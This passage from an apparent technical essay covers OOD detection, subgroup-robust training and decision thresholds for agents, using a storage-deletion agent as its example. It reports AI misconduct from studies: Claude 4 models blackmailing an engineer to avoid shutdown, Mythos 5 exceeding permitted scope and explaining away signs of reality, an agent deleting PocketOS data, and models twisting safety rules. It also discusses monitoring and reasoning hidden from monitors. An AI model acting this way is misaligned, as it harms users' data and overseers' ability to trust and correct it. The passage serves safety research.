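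*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detectors of this kind, cautions against reading an autoencoder's score as a probability that something is wrong.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to confidence thresholds in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that a classifier that has learned only from familiar classes can't be expected to identify anything else. *Position*, another version of the paper, gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that confidently mislabels an aeroplane. Such a classifier measures whether an image is more like a cat or a dog, so an aeroplane can score highly for one without resembling either.

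Disagreement in an ensemble can also fail to track error. *BCPPO* (2026) examined 223,607 steps taken by agents in simulated environments, where an ensemble of networks estimated the future cost of each action. Disagreement flagged decisions near a boundary well, with a score of 0.868, where 0.5 is guessing. But its correlation with the size of the prediction error was −0.03, and it scored only 0.52 at identifying the worst tenth of the errors.

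A better scoring method can't remove the difficulty. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no method can guarantee better-than-chance results without assumptions about which shifts matter. Roughly speaking, any useful detector has to leave some inputs unflagged, and the unexpected cases may be concentrated among those.

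When the cases a detector looks for are rare, most of its flags can be false alarms, even if the detector is good. Suppose 0.1% of temporary volumes are live, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the disposable ones. Only about 7% of the volumes it flags will be live. That is tolerable if a second check takes little effort. Bayram and colleagues describe drift detectors with two layers, one to warn and one to confirm. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, which Anthropic used to look for further break-ins by its models. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, narrowed 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million for Claude to review.

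### A property that leaves no trace

All these methods look for unfamiliar inputs, but a temporary volume that holds live data may look entirely familiar. If the agent's inputs are the tag, the size and the creation date, and live volumes have the same tags, sizes and dates as disposable ones, no detector can distinguish them. Let *x* be the inputs and *u* the hidden property, and let the detector be any rule that flags some values of *x*. Then

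if p(x | u = live) = p(x | u = disposable), then P(flag | live) = P(flag | disposable)

A detector that flags 10% of the disposable volumes will also flag 10% of the live ones, so choosing 10% of volumes at random for inspection would work equally well.

The same argument applies when only some live volumes differ detectably from disposable ones. Suppose one live volume in five has a feature that never occurs in disposable volumes, and the other four look exactly like disposable ones. If a detector flags 1% of disposable volumes, it can catch at most 0.2 + 0.8 × 1% = 20.8% of the live ones.

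Concept drift can be undetectable in the same way. If the company moves its backups onto its live volumes and the agent's inputs contain no information about backups, the agent needs another input, such as a list of backup locations, to detect the change.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

In CoinRun, the misplaced coin is visible on the screen. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether standard detectors could use this visible difference to signal when an agent should ask for help.

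The researchers trained one agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, and a second, the "expert", with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with the coin moved. Whenever a detector's score passed its threshold, the expert chose the next action. The researchers varied the threshold so that they could compare detection methods at the same rate of expert help.

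Five detectors used the agent's confidence in its next move. With each of them, the agent reached the coin more often than it did alone, even when it rarely asked for help, and all five worked about equally well. But the agent mostly asked for help at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level.

Deep SVDD did slightly better than the confidence measures when it used the screen image, and clearly better when it used the agent's activations, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Neither version beat asking at random, which did about as well as Deep SVDD and significantly better than the confidence measures.

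Reaching the coin is an imperfect measure of detection, because an expert's help early in a level is useful whether or not anything looked odd. Random requests come throughout the level, so some of them bring this early help. Trinh and colleagues also checked when the version of Deep SVDD that used activations asked for help, and found no correlation with the appearance of the coin. That version seems to have helped for the same reason that random requests did.

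Confidence does better when a new setting mainly makes the task harder. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including a version of CoinRun that changed the difficulty of the levels instead of the coin's position. Each request for help carried a penalty, and the comparison covered a range of penalties. Confidence thresholds significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. Asking at random again did well, and no method came first in more than three environments.

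The two results fit together if confidence mostly reflects how hard it is to choose the next move. A difficult level can leave an agent with several moves that look equally good, but moving the coin doesn't make the choice harder, because running to the right is as easy as it was in training.

### Pairs of cases that differ in one detail

A developer can construct contrast pairs instead of waiting for misleading cases to turn up. A contrast pair consists of two cases that are identical except for one property. The system's answer should change in the right direction if that property is relevant and stay the same if it isn't.

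| First case | Second case | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The log shows no recent writes | The log shows writes in the past hour | Changes from "delete" to "keep" |
| The volume's name is "build-7" | The volume's name is "build-8" | Stays the same |

A system needs to pass both tests. An agent that deletes whatever has a "temporary" tag never changes its answer, so it passes on every pair with an irrelevant change and fails on every pair with a relevant one. An agent that flips a coin gets both answers right in a quarter of the pairs with a relevant change and gives matching answers in half of the pairs with an irrelevant one.

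Scoring each pair as a unit also matters, because a model that always gives the same warning can get half of the individual questions right without responding to the property at all, but it gets none of the pairs right. The medication test from Hou and colleagues is therefore more informative about sensitivity to the property when scored by linked pairs rather than by single questions.

Language models and agents often behave differently from one attempt to the next, so the test has to compare rates, as Anthropic did when it reran Claude Opus 4.7 with altered evidence. If each version were run 100 times, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.6 points. The 2-point change from showing the business's age could then easily be chance, while the 46-point drop from a notice that access wasn't permitted would be much too large for chance to explain.

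An edit can change more than its author intends. Adding recent writes to a log, for example, also implies that a program is running, and the agent may be responding to that. Single edits also miss combinations, and a property may matter only alongside another one. Asthma matters to the choice of labetalol only for a patient who might otherwise get that drug. A case with ten yes-or-no properties has 1,024 possible versions, and single edits to it produce only ten of them.

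### Who decides what is relevant?

Somebody has to decide which properties go into which test. For the storage agent, the log and the volume's number are easy to place, but the team that created the volume is harder. A team's name doesn't make a deletion harmful, but if one team often puts databases on temporary volumes, its name is evidence about what a volume holds, and it is sensible for the agent to take extra care with that team's volumes. A test that required identical treatment would count this as a fault.

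The test's author can avoid this by stating in both cases what the volume holds. The team's name then adds no information, and the answer should stay the same.

Whether a feature is relevant depends on the decision as well as the category. A chest drain, for example, is irrelevant to whether a patient has a pneumothorax but relevant to which patient the doctor should see first. A developer who tested only the diagnosis would mark the drain as irrelevant, and a model trained to ignore it would be worse at prioritizing patients.

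In medicine, test writers can rely on other people's judgement, as Hou and colleagues did when they took their relevant details from prescribing rules. Moral cases have no comparable authority. Jin and colleagues asked members of the public whether each breach of a rule was acceptable, Pattison and colleagues wrote their own criteria for when a rule does not deserve to be obeyed, and Fitzgerald relabelled the edited stories working alone. A model's score on a moral test therefore partly measures its agreement with the people who supplied the answers.

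If developers leave out the pairs on which people disagree, they can't measure how the model handles contested exceptions. Reporting those pairs separately, with the share of people on each side, would at least show whose view the model tends to follow. Asking the people who would bear the consequences also helps, because they may know of properties that the developers don't. For example, the engineer who put a customer database on a temporary volume could have supplied the relevant pair.

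### Looking inside the model

A model may detect that something doesn't fit without mentioning it. Its written reasoning can even make a monitor less suspicious, as happened with Mythos 5. Researchers therefore also try to read a model's activations.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. Since the model computes its activations from its inputs, a probe can't recover a property if the inputs contain no information about it. A probe may also miss information that the inputs do contain, because a network can discard whatever didn't help it in training.

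That seems to have happened in CoinRun. Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies directly on the test levels to decide, at each step, whether the agent or the expert should move. One received the screen image and the other the agent's activations. Both did far better than any of the detectors, and better than the expert playing alone. The policy with the screen image gave the expert control 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy with the activations did so 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to give the expert control near ledges, where the coin often was.

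Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's activations don't represent the coin at all. Their evidence is indirect, since the agent may have asked for help near ledges because doing so worked well enough. A probe trained to locate the coin would have tested the idea more directly.

Danesh and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 of 19 environments, where policies that could observe the environment did better than those limited to the agent's internals. They infer that an agent trained only to work alone develops little information about its own uncertainty that others can easily extract.

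Large language models learn from much more varied data, so they are more likely to represent things that a particular task never rewarded. To probe for one of those things, a developer still has to choose the property in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that translates activations into ordinary text without labelled examples. Such a translation can reveal a property that nobody thought to look for, which neither a probe nor a contrast pair can do. However, the description may be false even if it is fluent.

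The clearest positive result comes from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that translated activations showed the model recognised it was being evaluated, though it did not say so. A model can therefore represent a fact about its situation that does not appear in its written output. The evidence is less clear for the hacking exercise, in which Mythos 5 mistook a real setting for a test. Translations indicated that something was real in 19% of the actions where the model referred to a simulation. That would mean very little if translations indicated the same thing nearly as often, say in 15% of such actions, in an exercise that really was simulated.

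A useful monitor would also have to distinguish runs that go wrong from runs that don't. The tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provide both. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, which leaves 34 for comparison. Because nine is a small sample, a monitor that caught all of them could still miss a quarter of such runs in the long term.

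Other tools are at an earlier stage. The Jacobian lens reads out concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably detects intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but they ask readers to treat the result like an informal talk at a lab meeting. Their result also concerns reasoning steps in general, and a model might represent those well while representing a misleading category badly.

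The need for such tools is growing as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. Anthropic already bases monitors for its deployed models on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

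## Training systems to respond to the relevant properties

A developer who finds that a system ignores a property can try to train the system to respond to it. Giving more weight to the neglected subgroups may be enough if the training data include some cases from every subgroup. But if the property and the label always coincide in the data, someone has to supply information that the data lack.

### When the subgroups are known

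Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss on whichever subgroup has the highest one. If Lₛ(f) is the average loss of model *f* on subgroup *s*, the aim is to find the model with the smallest value of

maxₛ Lₛ(f)

Suppose one subgroup makes up 95% of cases and another makes up 5%. One model has losses of 0.1 on the common subgroup and 0.9 on the rare one, for an average of 0.14. A second model has losses of 0.2 and 0.3, for an average of 0.205. Ordinary training selects the first model because its average loss is lower. Group DRO selects the second because its worst loss is 0.3 instead of 0.9. The second model would also have the lower average if the rare subgroup made up more than one in seven cases.

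To find such a model, the training program gives each subgroup a weight and keeps raising the weights of the subgroups with the highest losses. This can work well when the developer knows the subgroup of every training example. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, in *No Subclass Left Behind*, tested it on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which a model must pick out the blond people. Only 6% of the blond people are men. Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst subgroup from 41.1% to 85.9%, while overall accuracy fell from 95.7% to 93.6%.

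Group DRO is cautious because its formula leaves out the subgroups' shares. Suppose the storage agent's loss is the value lost through a mistake, which is 5 for keeping a disposable volume and 1,000 for deleting a live one. If the agent can't tell the two apart, deleting every temporary volume has a worst-subgroup loss of 1,000, and keeping every one has a worst-subgroup loss of 5. Group DRO therefore favours keeping them all, whether 5% of them are live or 0.1%. That is the right policy at 5%, but at 0.1% it loses on average about 4 more per volume than deleting them all, which makes sense only if the company doesn't know the share of live volumes or expects it to rise.

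If the agent can read a log that identifies the live volumes, it can spare them and delete the rest, so it no longer has to choose between the subgroups. Group DRO then pushes it to use the log.

### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a neural network turns the features that the earlier layers extract into an answer. In last-layer retraining, the developer trains the whole network in the ordinary way, then freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer on data in which every subgroup is equally common. If the subgroups are not labelled, the developer can balance the classes instead.

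This takes little computing power. It helps if the network already extracts the relevant feature but gives it too little weight, as seems to have happened with some features in the BREEDS tests.

Yang and colleagues tested when balancing the data helps, as part of their comparison of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. They balanced the data while training either the earlier layers or the last layer, and compared worst-group accuracy with that of ordinary training.

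| Type of shift | Change from balancing the earlier layers' data | Change from balancing the last layer's data |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

So a model that relies on a misleading background has usually learned the features it needs. But when an attribute is rare in training, the model learns poor features for it, and a new last layer can't fix that. Neither remedy helped with attributes that were missing from training.

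The same pattern appears in the scores of complete algorithms. Yang and colleagues tested each algorithm with 16 random combinations of settings and repeated the best one three times. With no subgroup labels, ordinary training averaged 59.9% on the worst group across the 12 datasets. Group DRO, which can protect only the worst class without those labels, averaged 64.5%, and a last-layer method called DFR averaged 66.2%.

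These averages combine very different results. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.8%. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, DFR lowered it from 66.4% to 63.8%. On Living17, a BREEDS dataset in which every test subgroup is new, ordinary training scored 27.7% and the best other algorithm scored 33.1%.

A developer also has to choose an algorithm's settings and decide when to stop training. Earlier research suggested that this requires a validation set with subgroup labels, because choosing by average accuracy could lower accuracy on the worst group by over 20 points. Yang and colleagues found that developers can instead choose the version with the highest accuracy on its worst class, which doesn't require subgroup labels. Compared with choosing by subgroup, this lowered worst-group accuracy by less than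 2 points on average. On CheXpert, the loss was 0.4 points when stopping by worst-class accuracy and 30.9 points when stopping by overall accuracy.

Worst-class accuracy, like overall accuracy, can still hide poor performance on a small subgroup. Subgroup labels in the training data remained useful for algorithms designed to use them, such as group DRO.

Newer results suggest that better features have helped at least as much as better algorithms. Yang and colleagues already found that pretraining on larger and more varied collections of images consistently improved worst-group accuracy. The recent high score on Waterbirds also came from CLIP, a model pretrained this way. Tabular data is harder because most shifts there change the relation between inputs and outcomes, and reweighting old cases can't teach a model what has changed since.

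### When nobody has labelled the subgroups

Sohoni and colleagues' method, GEORGE, estimates the subgroups and then protects the worst of them:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way.
2. For each training example, record the activations just before the last layer.
3. Within each class, group the examples with similar activations into clusters.
4. Train a new model with group DRO, treating each cluster as a subgroup.

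Standard clustering programs often missed small clusters, which tend to contain the rare cases on which a model does worst. GEORGE therefore makes more clusters than seem necessary and discards those that look spurious.

The clusters are likely to match the neglected subgroups. If two subgroups in the same class had identical activations, the model would give them the same answers and be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means the activations differ, and the larger the gap, the easier the subgroups are to separate.

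The argument works only for subgroups with the same correct answer. To apply GEORGE to the storage agent, a developer would have to sort past volumes by what the agent should have done with them. Among the volumes it should have kept, those tagged "temporary" might then form their own cluster, because the agent deletes them and keeps the others. Clustering everything tagged "temporary" might not separate live volumes from disposable ones, since the two can look identical to the agent.

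On Waterbirds, GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2%, compared with 90.7% for group DRO with the true labels. On CelebA it reached only 52.4%, far below the 85.9% achieved with the true labels. The cluster that best matched the blond men contained 90% of them, but they made up only 13% of it, so most of the extra weight went to other people. When Sohoni and colleagues used activations from a large pretrained image model instead, the CelebA score rose to 86.0%, but GEORGE did worse on Waterbirds.

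Finding a subgroup can be more useful than retraining on it. In a set of skin lesion images, 60% of clustering runs split one kind of benign image into two groups that nobody had labelled. In one group, 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy to diagnose, compared with under 7% in the other. Retraining raised the model's score on the biopsy cases only slightly, from 0.872 to 0.881 (guessing would score 0.5), and lowered its overall score from 0.956 to 0.935. But a hospital that knew about these cases could set a different threshold for them, so that the model missed fewer cancers.

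### When two features always coincide

Group DRO, last-layer retraining and GEORGE all need at least a few training examples in which the label is misleading, because a subgroup with no examples has no loss to reduce.

The simplest remedy is to add training cases in which the features that usually occur together don't. This worked with the coin in CoinRun. A developer who can't build such cases, or doesn't know which features occur together, may still have unlabelled cases from the setting where the system will be used.

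Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use these to find out what the training data leave open. Suppose every training photograph of a cow has grass behind it and every photograph of a camel has sand. A model can score perfectly by recognising either the animal or the ground. Their method, DivDis, trains a network with several output layers, called heads, that share the same features. Each head has to answer correctly on the labelled photographs, but on unlabelled ones the heads should answer independently of one another. The method minimises

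Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ × Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ × Σᵢ R(fᵢ)

L(fᵢ) is the loss of head *i* on the labelled data. I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads on the unlabelled data, meaning how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. R(fᵢ) is a penalty that stops a head from giving nearly every unlabelled case the same answer. The developer sets λ₁ and λ₂ to control how much each part counts.

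Rewarding the heads for disagreeing would be simpler, but it could produce two heads that use the same feature in opposite ways. Suppose there are 100 unlabelled volumes, with 25 for each combination of tag and contents. A head that goes by the tag and a head that goes by the contents agree on 50 of them, and knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. A head that always gives the opposite answer to the tag head disagrees with it on all 100, but it also depends entirely on the tag, and the mutual information between their answers is as high as it can be.

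Real volumes won't be so evenly spread. If only 5% of temporary volumes are live and hardly any permanent ones are disposable, two sensible rules will almost always agree. Training the heads to be independent could then make one of them rely on something irrelevant, such as volume size.

Once the heads differ, a person has to choose the right one. The most efficient way is to label the few cases on which the heads disagree most, such as a cow on sand, and keep the head that gets the most of them right. A person can also choose without new labels by inspecting which part of the image each head relies on. In tests where the label and the misleading feature coincided completely, DivDis with four labels from the new setting did better than two other methods that used 128.

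The labels can only select among the heads DivDis trained. Lee and colleagues normally used two heads, but many more rules may fit the training data. If neither head has learned the right rule, the four labels will select the better of two wrong rules.

ACE, the method that Aligned AI tried on CoinRun, also produced candidate goals and left the choice to a person. Its results suggest that the candidates are useful even before anyone chooses between them. An agent that pursued the average of the two goals improved on the standard agent by about half as much as an agent that pursued the chosen goal. Averaging works in CoinRun because an agent can collect the coin on its way to the end of the level. An agent that must either delete a volume or keep it has no such compromise available.

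### Teaching examples or teaching reasons

With a language model, a developer can supply the missing information in words. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show this in *Model Spec Midtraining* using two copies of a small Llama model. They first trained each copy on documents explaining why an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a belief in affordable products, and the other's to a fondness for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed the preferences.

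When asked about subjects that the conversations had never mentioned, one copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics. The conversations were equally consistent with both values, so the documents determined which one each copy learned.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, applied the idea to a safety failure. In 2025, Anthropic had tested models in fictional scenarios where an AI agent could protect itself or its assigned goal by acting unethically. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and included almost nothing about an AI with tools facing an ethical conflict. In such cases, the model seems to have relied on what it had learned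 from general text, including science fiction.

They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios, all ending with the AI behaving well. They then generated new transcripts using extra instructions that made the AI explain its ethical reasons, and removed those instructions before training. Finally, they tried "difficult advice" data, which was much less like the test. In this data, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice without acting or using tools.

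| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Harmful choices, averaged over three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on good behaviour alone achieved surprisingly little, even though the training scenarios closely resembled the tests. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set, so differences in the number of transcripts don't explain this.

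The quality of the advice also mattered a great deal. In the last step of producing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%.

It is less certain that the reasons themselves made the difference. The most effective instructions also told the AI to be open about its uncertainty, follow established rules and leave the final decision to people. The transcripts may therefore have taught it to defer, as well as teaching it why blackmail is wrong. The rewriting could also have improved the answers in several ways at once.

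The advice data are more persuasive because they differ so much from the tests. The model trained on them also did better than the others on a broader behaviour audit. Training directly on scenarios like the tests can hide a problem instead of fixing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5.

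Training on documents can help here too. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through further reinforcement learning, although that training consisted of tasks about avoiding harm.

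Li and colleagues compared documents with examples more directly, using two open models with 32 billion parameters and a similar set of scenarios. One model initially made harmful choices 68% of the time. Training it on examples with written reasoning lowered this to 48%, while training it on documents and then on examples lowered it to 5%. For the other model, the rates after the same two methods were 14% and 7%. With enough examples (up to 80,000), training that model on examples alone worked about as well as training it on documents first, so the documents reduced the number of examples needed but didn't achieve anything that more examples couldn't.

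A developer can also reward a model for reasoning in a particular way. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) used 680 dilemmas on which people disagree, such as whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. They had Claude Sonnet 4 decide what each of three moral theories would recommend. They then trained a separate copy of a small Qwen model for each theory, using 119 dilemmas on which the theories differed. The reward was 3 points for choosing the recommended action and minus 1 for choosing the other action. Each word associated with the theory added 0.3 points, up to a maximum of 2.

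On 50 new dilemmas, the score for utilitarianism (producing the most good) rose from 0.207 to 0.964. The score for deontology (meeting one's obligations) rose from 0.207 to 0.657, then fell with further training. Training on virtue ethics, which asks what a good person would do, did not raise the score above its starting value of 0.586.

These scores compare the theories with one another through a formula that can magnify small differences, so 0.964 doesn't mean the model made the utilitarian choice 96% of the time. An and Du also report each copy's best score on the test dilemmas at any point in training, which makes the results look better than scores from a fixed stopping point would. A model can learn to use the words "duty" and "obligation" without learning when something else outweighs a duty, and since An and Du didn't train a copy on the actions alone, the experiment can't show whether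 rewarding the vocabulary helped.

### How far the lessons carry

Some attempts to improve a model's behaviour with documents have failed, but Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found an effect in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI. The models behaved worse when trained on more documents about badly behaved AIs and better when trained on more about well-behaved ones.

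OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to repeat this on a model similar to o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents in which AIs behaved well, another on the same number in which they behaved badly, and a third on neither set. All three then had the usual training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

The copies ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, but the gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. On more realistic chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad behaviour mostly scored about the same. The average scores of all three copies did not differ significantly on tests with tools. On one chat test about human wellbeing, the copy trained on bad behaviour did better than the copy trained on good behaviour. OpenAI suggests that documents about misbehaviour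 may have helped the model learn what to avoid.

The documents in OpenAI's experiment did include the AI's reasons for its choice, so a stated reason is not always enough. A model may also need examples of good behaviour after it trains on the documents. Li and colleagues found that documents and examples together had a much larger effect than either alone. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's documents and stories reduced blackmail even when the only training that followed was on general conversations. The two companies also used different documents, models and tests, any of which might explain why their results differed.

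Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from May, in which some training carried over to unfamiliar situations and some didn't, but it is a reason not to assume the successes will extend to every situation. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and mid-sized Claude models and a limited set of fictional scenarios, and they say their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

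Anthropic has used these techniques on every model it has released since Opus 4.5, including Opus 4.6, which powered the agent that deleted PocketOS's data. Training a model to reason well about harm doesn't necessarily train it to check whether an action will cause harm. The blackmail scenarios make the stakes clear, so a model that understands why blackmail is wrong has enough information to refuse, but the PocketOS agent needed to find out what the volume was for before deleting it.

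### Exceptions that a model invents

The right choice in the blackmail tests is always to refrain, so a model that never broke a rule would get a perfect score. These tests therefore can't show whether a model recognises a justified exception, and training for them might even make it worse at this. Kutasov and colleagues' most effective instructions told the AI to speak out against an unjust rule but let people decide. A model that learned this might still refuse to help the journalist evade the censor.

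A model taught that rules have exceptions may make the opposite mistake and find exceptions where there are none. Li and colleagues observed a model reinterpreting its own safety rules to justify a harmful action, a version of this mistake that they call policy misuse. They compared three sets of documents built on the same five rules. One only stated the rules, another explained the reasons for them, and the third divided them into a larger number of detailed rules.

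| Documents | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with more detailed rules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Here, giving the model reasons for the rules led it to make fewer excuses, presumably because a rule is harder to twist when its purpose is clear. But the explanations were written to make the model want to follow the rules, and the tests again included no case where breaking one was right. These rates also don't show what a stronger model would do during a long task, such as the one in which Mythos 5 kept explaining away signs of the real internet.

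Even a fairly accurate model can be wrong about most of the exceptions it makes if real ones are rare. Suppose one case in 1,000 is a real exception, and the model identifies 90% of those but also treats 1% of ordinary cases as exceptions. In 1,000 cases, it will make an average of about 0.9 justified exceptions and ten unjustified ones.

Whether this does more harm than good depends on what the exception permits. If the storage agent normally deletes temporary volumes and makes exceptions by keeping some, the ten mistakes cost 50 and the justified exceptions save 900. If its rule is instead never to delete a permanent volume, and one permanent volume in 1,000 is disposable, the justified exceptions save 4.5 in storage fees, while the ten mistakes destroy live data worth about 10,000. Developers can therefore let this agent make exceptions much more freely to keep a volume than to delete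 one. The difference is smaller where stopping also does harm, as when a model refuses to help someone in an emergency.

The choice of training examples can also encourage invented exceptions. If the model should help in every example where a user mentions an emergency, it may learn to treat the word "emergency" as a label that justifies an exception. Developers can guard against this with contrast pairs. They match each story about a real emergency with one in which the user also mentions an emergency but could safely wait, so the model should follow the rule. A model that responds only to the word then gets half of the examples wrong.

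This kind of training can work quickly when the right answers are clear, as it did for one of the models that had learned to choose option A. When people disagree about whether a story justifies breaking the rule, the model will learn the judgement of whoever wrote the pairs.

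## Choosing an action when the category may mislead

Training can't cover every exception, so an agent will sometimes have to decide what to do while unsure whether a category's usual consequences hold. It can act, hold back or check first. Suppose the storage agent can pay 2 for a check that reveals for certain whether a temporary volume holds live data, and let *p* be the chance that it does. The options are then worth, on average:

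- delete at once: 5 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p
- check, and delete only if the volume is disposable: 5 × (1 − p) − 2
- keep the volume: 0

Checking is better than deleting at once when p is above 0.2%, because the loss it prevents, 1,000 × p, is then more than its cost of 2. It is better than keeping the volume when p is below 60%, because 5 × (1 − p) is then more than 2. Above 60%, the agent should keep the volume without checking.

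If 0.1% of temporary volumes are live, the agent should skip the check, because checking would reduce the average gain from 3.995 to 2.995. At 5%, checking turns an average loss of 45.25 into an average gain of 2.75. Between 0.2% and about 0.5%, deleting everything without checking still makes money, but checking first would make more. An operator who looked only at the balance would find nothing wrong.

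Real checks make mistakes, and some losses are easier to repair than others. Let *g* be the gain from a good deletion, *L* the loss from a bad one, *k* the cost of the check and *m* the share of live volumes that it misses. Checking is the best option when

k / [(1 − m) × L] < p < (g − k) / (g + m × L)

| Situation | Delete at once if p is below | Keep without checking if p is above |
|---|---|---|
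| Original example | 0.2% | 60% |
| The only backups are on the volume, so the loss is 10,000 | 0.02% | 60% |
| The company can restore a deleted volume for 20 | 10% | 60% |
| The check misses one live volume in ten | 0.22% | 2.9% |
| The company can restore volumes, and the check misses one in ten | 11% | 43% |

An undo period like the one Railway added therefore reduces the need for checks as well as protecting data. If the loss from a mistake is only 20, the agent can delete a volume without checking first, even when one in twelve volumes is live.

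An unreliable check hardly changes how likely a volume must be to be live before the agent should start checking, but it greatly lowers the likelihood at which the agent should keep the volume without checking. If 5% of volumes are live and the check misses a tenth of them, checking loses an average of 2.25 per volume, so the agent would do better to keep them all.

### Not knowing the chance

An agent rarely knows p. Suppose it is 90% sure that the share of volumes that are live is still 0.1%, but sees a 10% chance that it has risen to 5%. For a single decision, the agent can use the weighted average, 0.59%, which is high enough to justify the check. Even a 3% chance of that rise would be enough. Over many volumes, checking is worth even more, because the agent learns from the results which share is right.

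This doesn't help an agent that has never thought of the property, since it can't estimate the risk and doesn't know what to check. *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events* (Wray, Jones and Laird, 2025) divides the situations an agent's designers didn't plan for into three categories.

| Category | Driving example | Storage counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Out of distribution: the features are familiar, but not these values | A car that trained at normal speeds has to go well over 100 mph | A volume is far larger than any in training |
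| Out of designed-feature scope: the inputs contain the relevant information, but the agent has no feature for it | A lane-following camera meets snow for the first time | The volume's notes mention a court order, and the agent has never learned what one means |
| Out of observation: the agent can't perceive what matters | A car near a volcano can't tell lava from rocks | The agent's inputs contain nothing about backups |

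In the first category, an agent may be able to extrapolate. In the second, it has to work out what the information means. In the third, thinking won't help until the agent gets another source of information.

A common safeguard is a fixed fallback, such as having a drone return to base when something unfamiliar happens. Wray and colleagues object that the drone abandons its mission and learns nothing, and that the designers still have to foresee when the fallback should apply and whether it will be safe. They propose that an agent should first make quick, general judgements about how novel and urgent the situation is and how much control the agent has, then choose between a fast response and longer thought. They took the idea from psychological theories of emotion and have not yet built it. Their objection is weaker for the storage agent than for a drone, because the storage agent's fallback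 is to keep a volume, which costs very little.

### Working through a new conflict

Sometimes the agent does notice a problem because two of its instructions conflict. A court order to preserve records might apply to a volume that the company's rules tell the agent to delete. Jones, Wray and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, outline a process for such cases, which would work like this for the court order:

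1. Recognise that the conflict is new, before acting on the usual policy. The agent has never had to delete and preserve the same volume.
2. Assess what kind of conflict it is. The instructions may truly contradict each other, or the agent may just not know whether the order covers this volume.
3. Widen the information considered. The agent looks up who issued the order, which records it covers and whether a copy would satisfy it.
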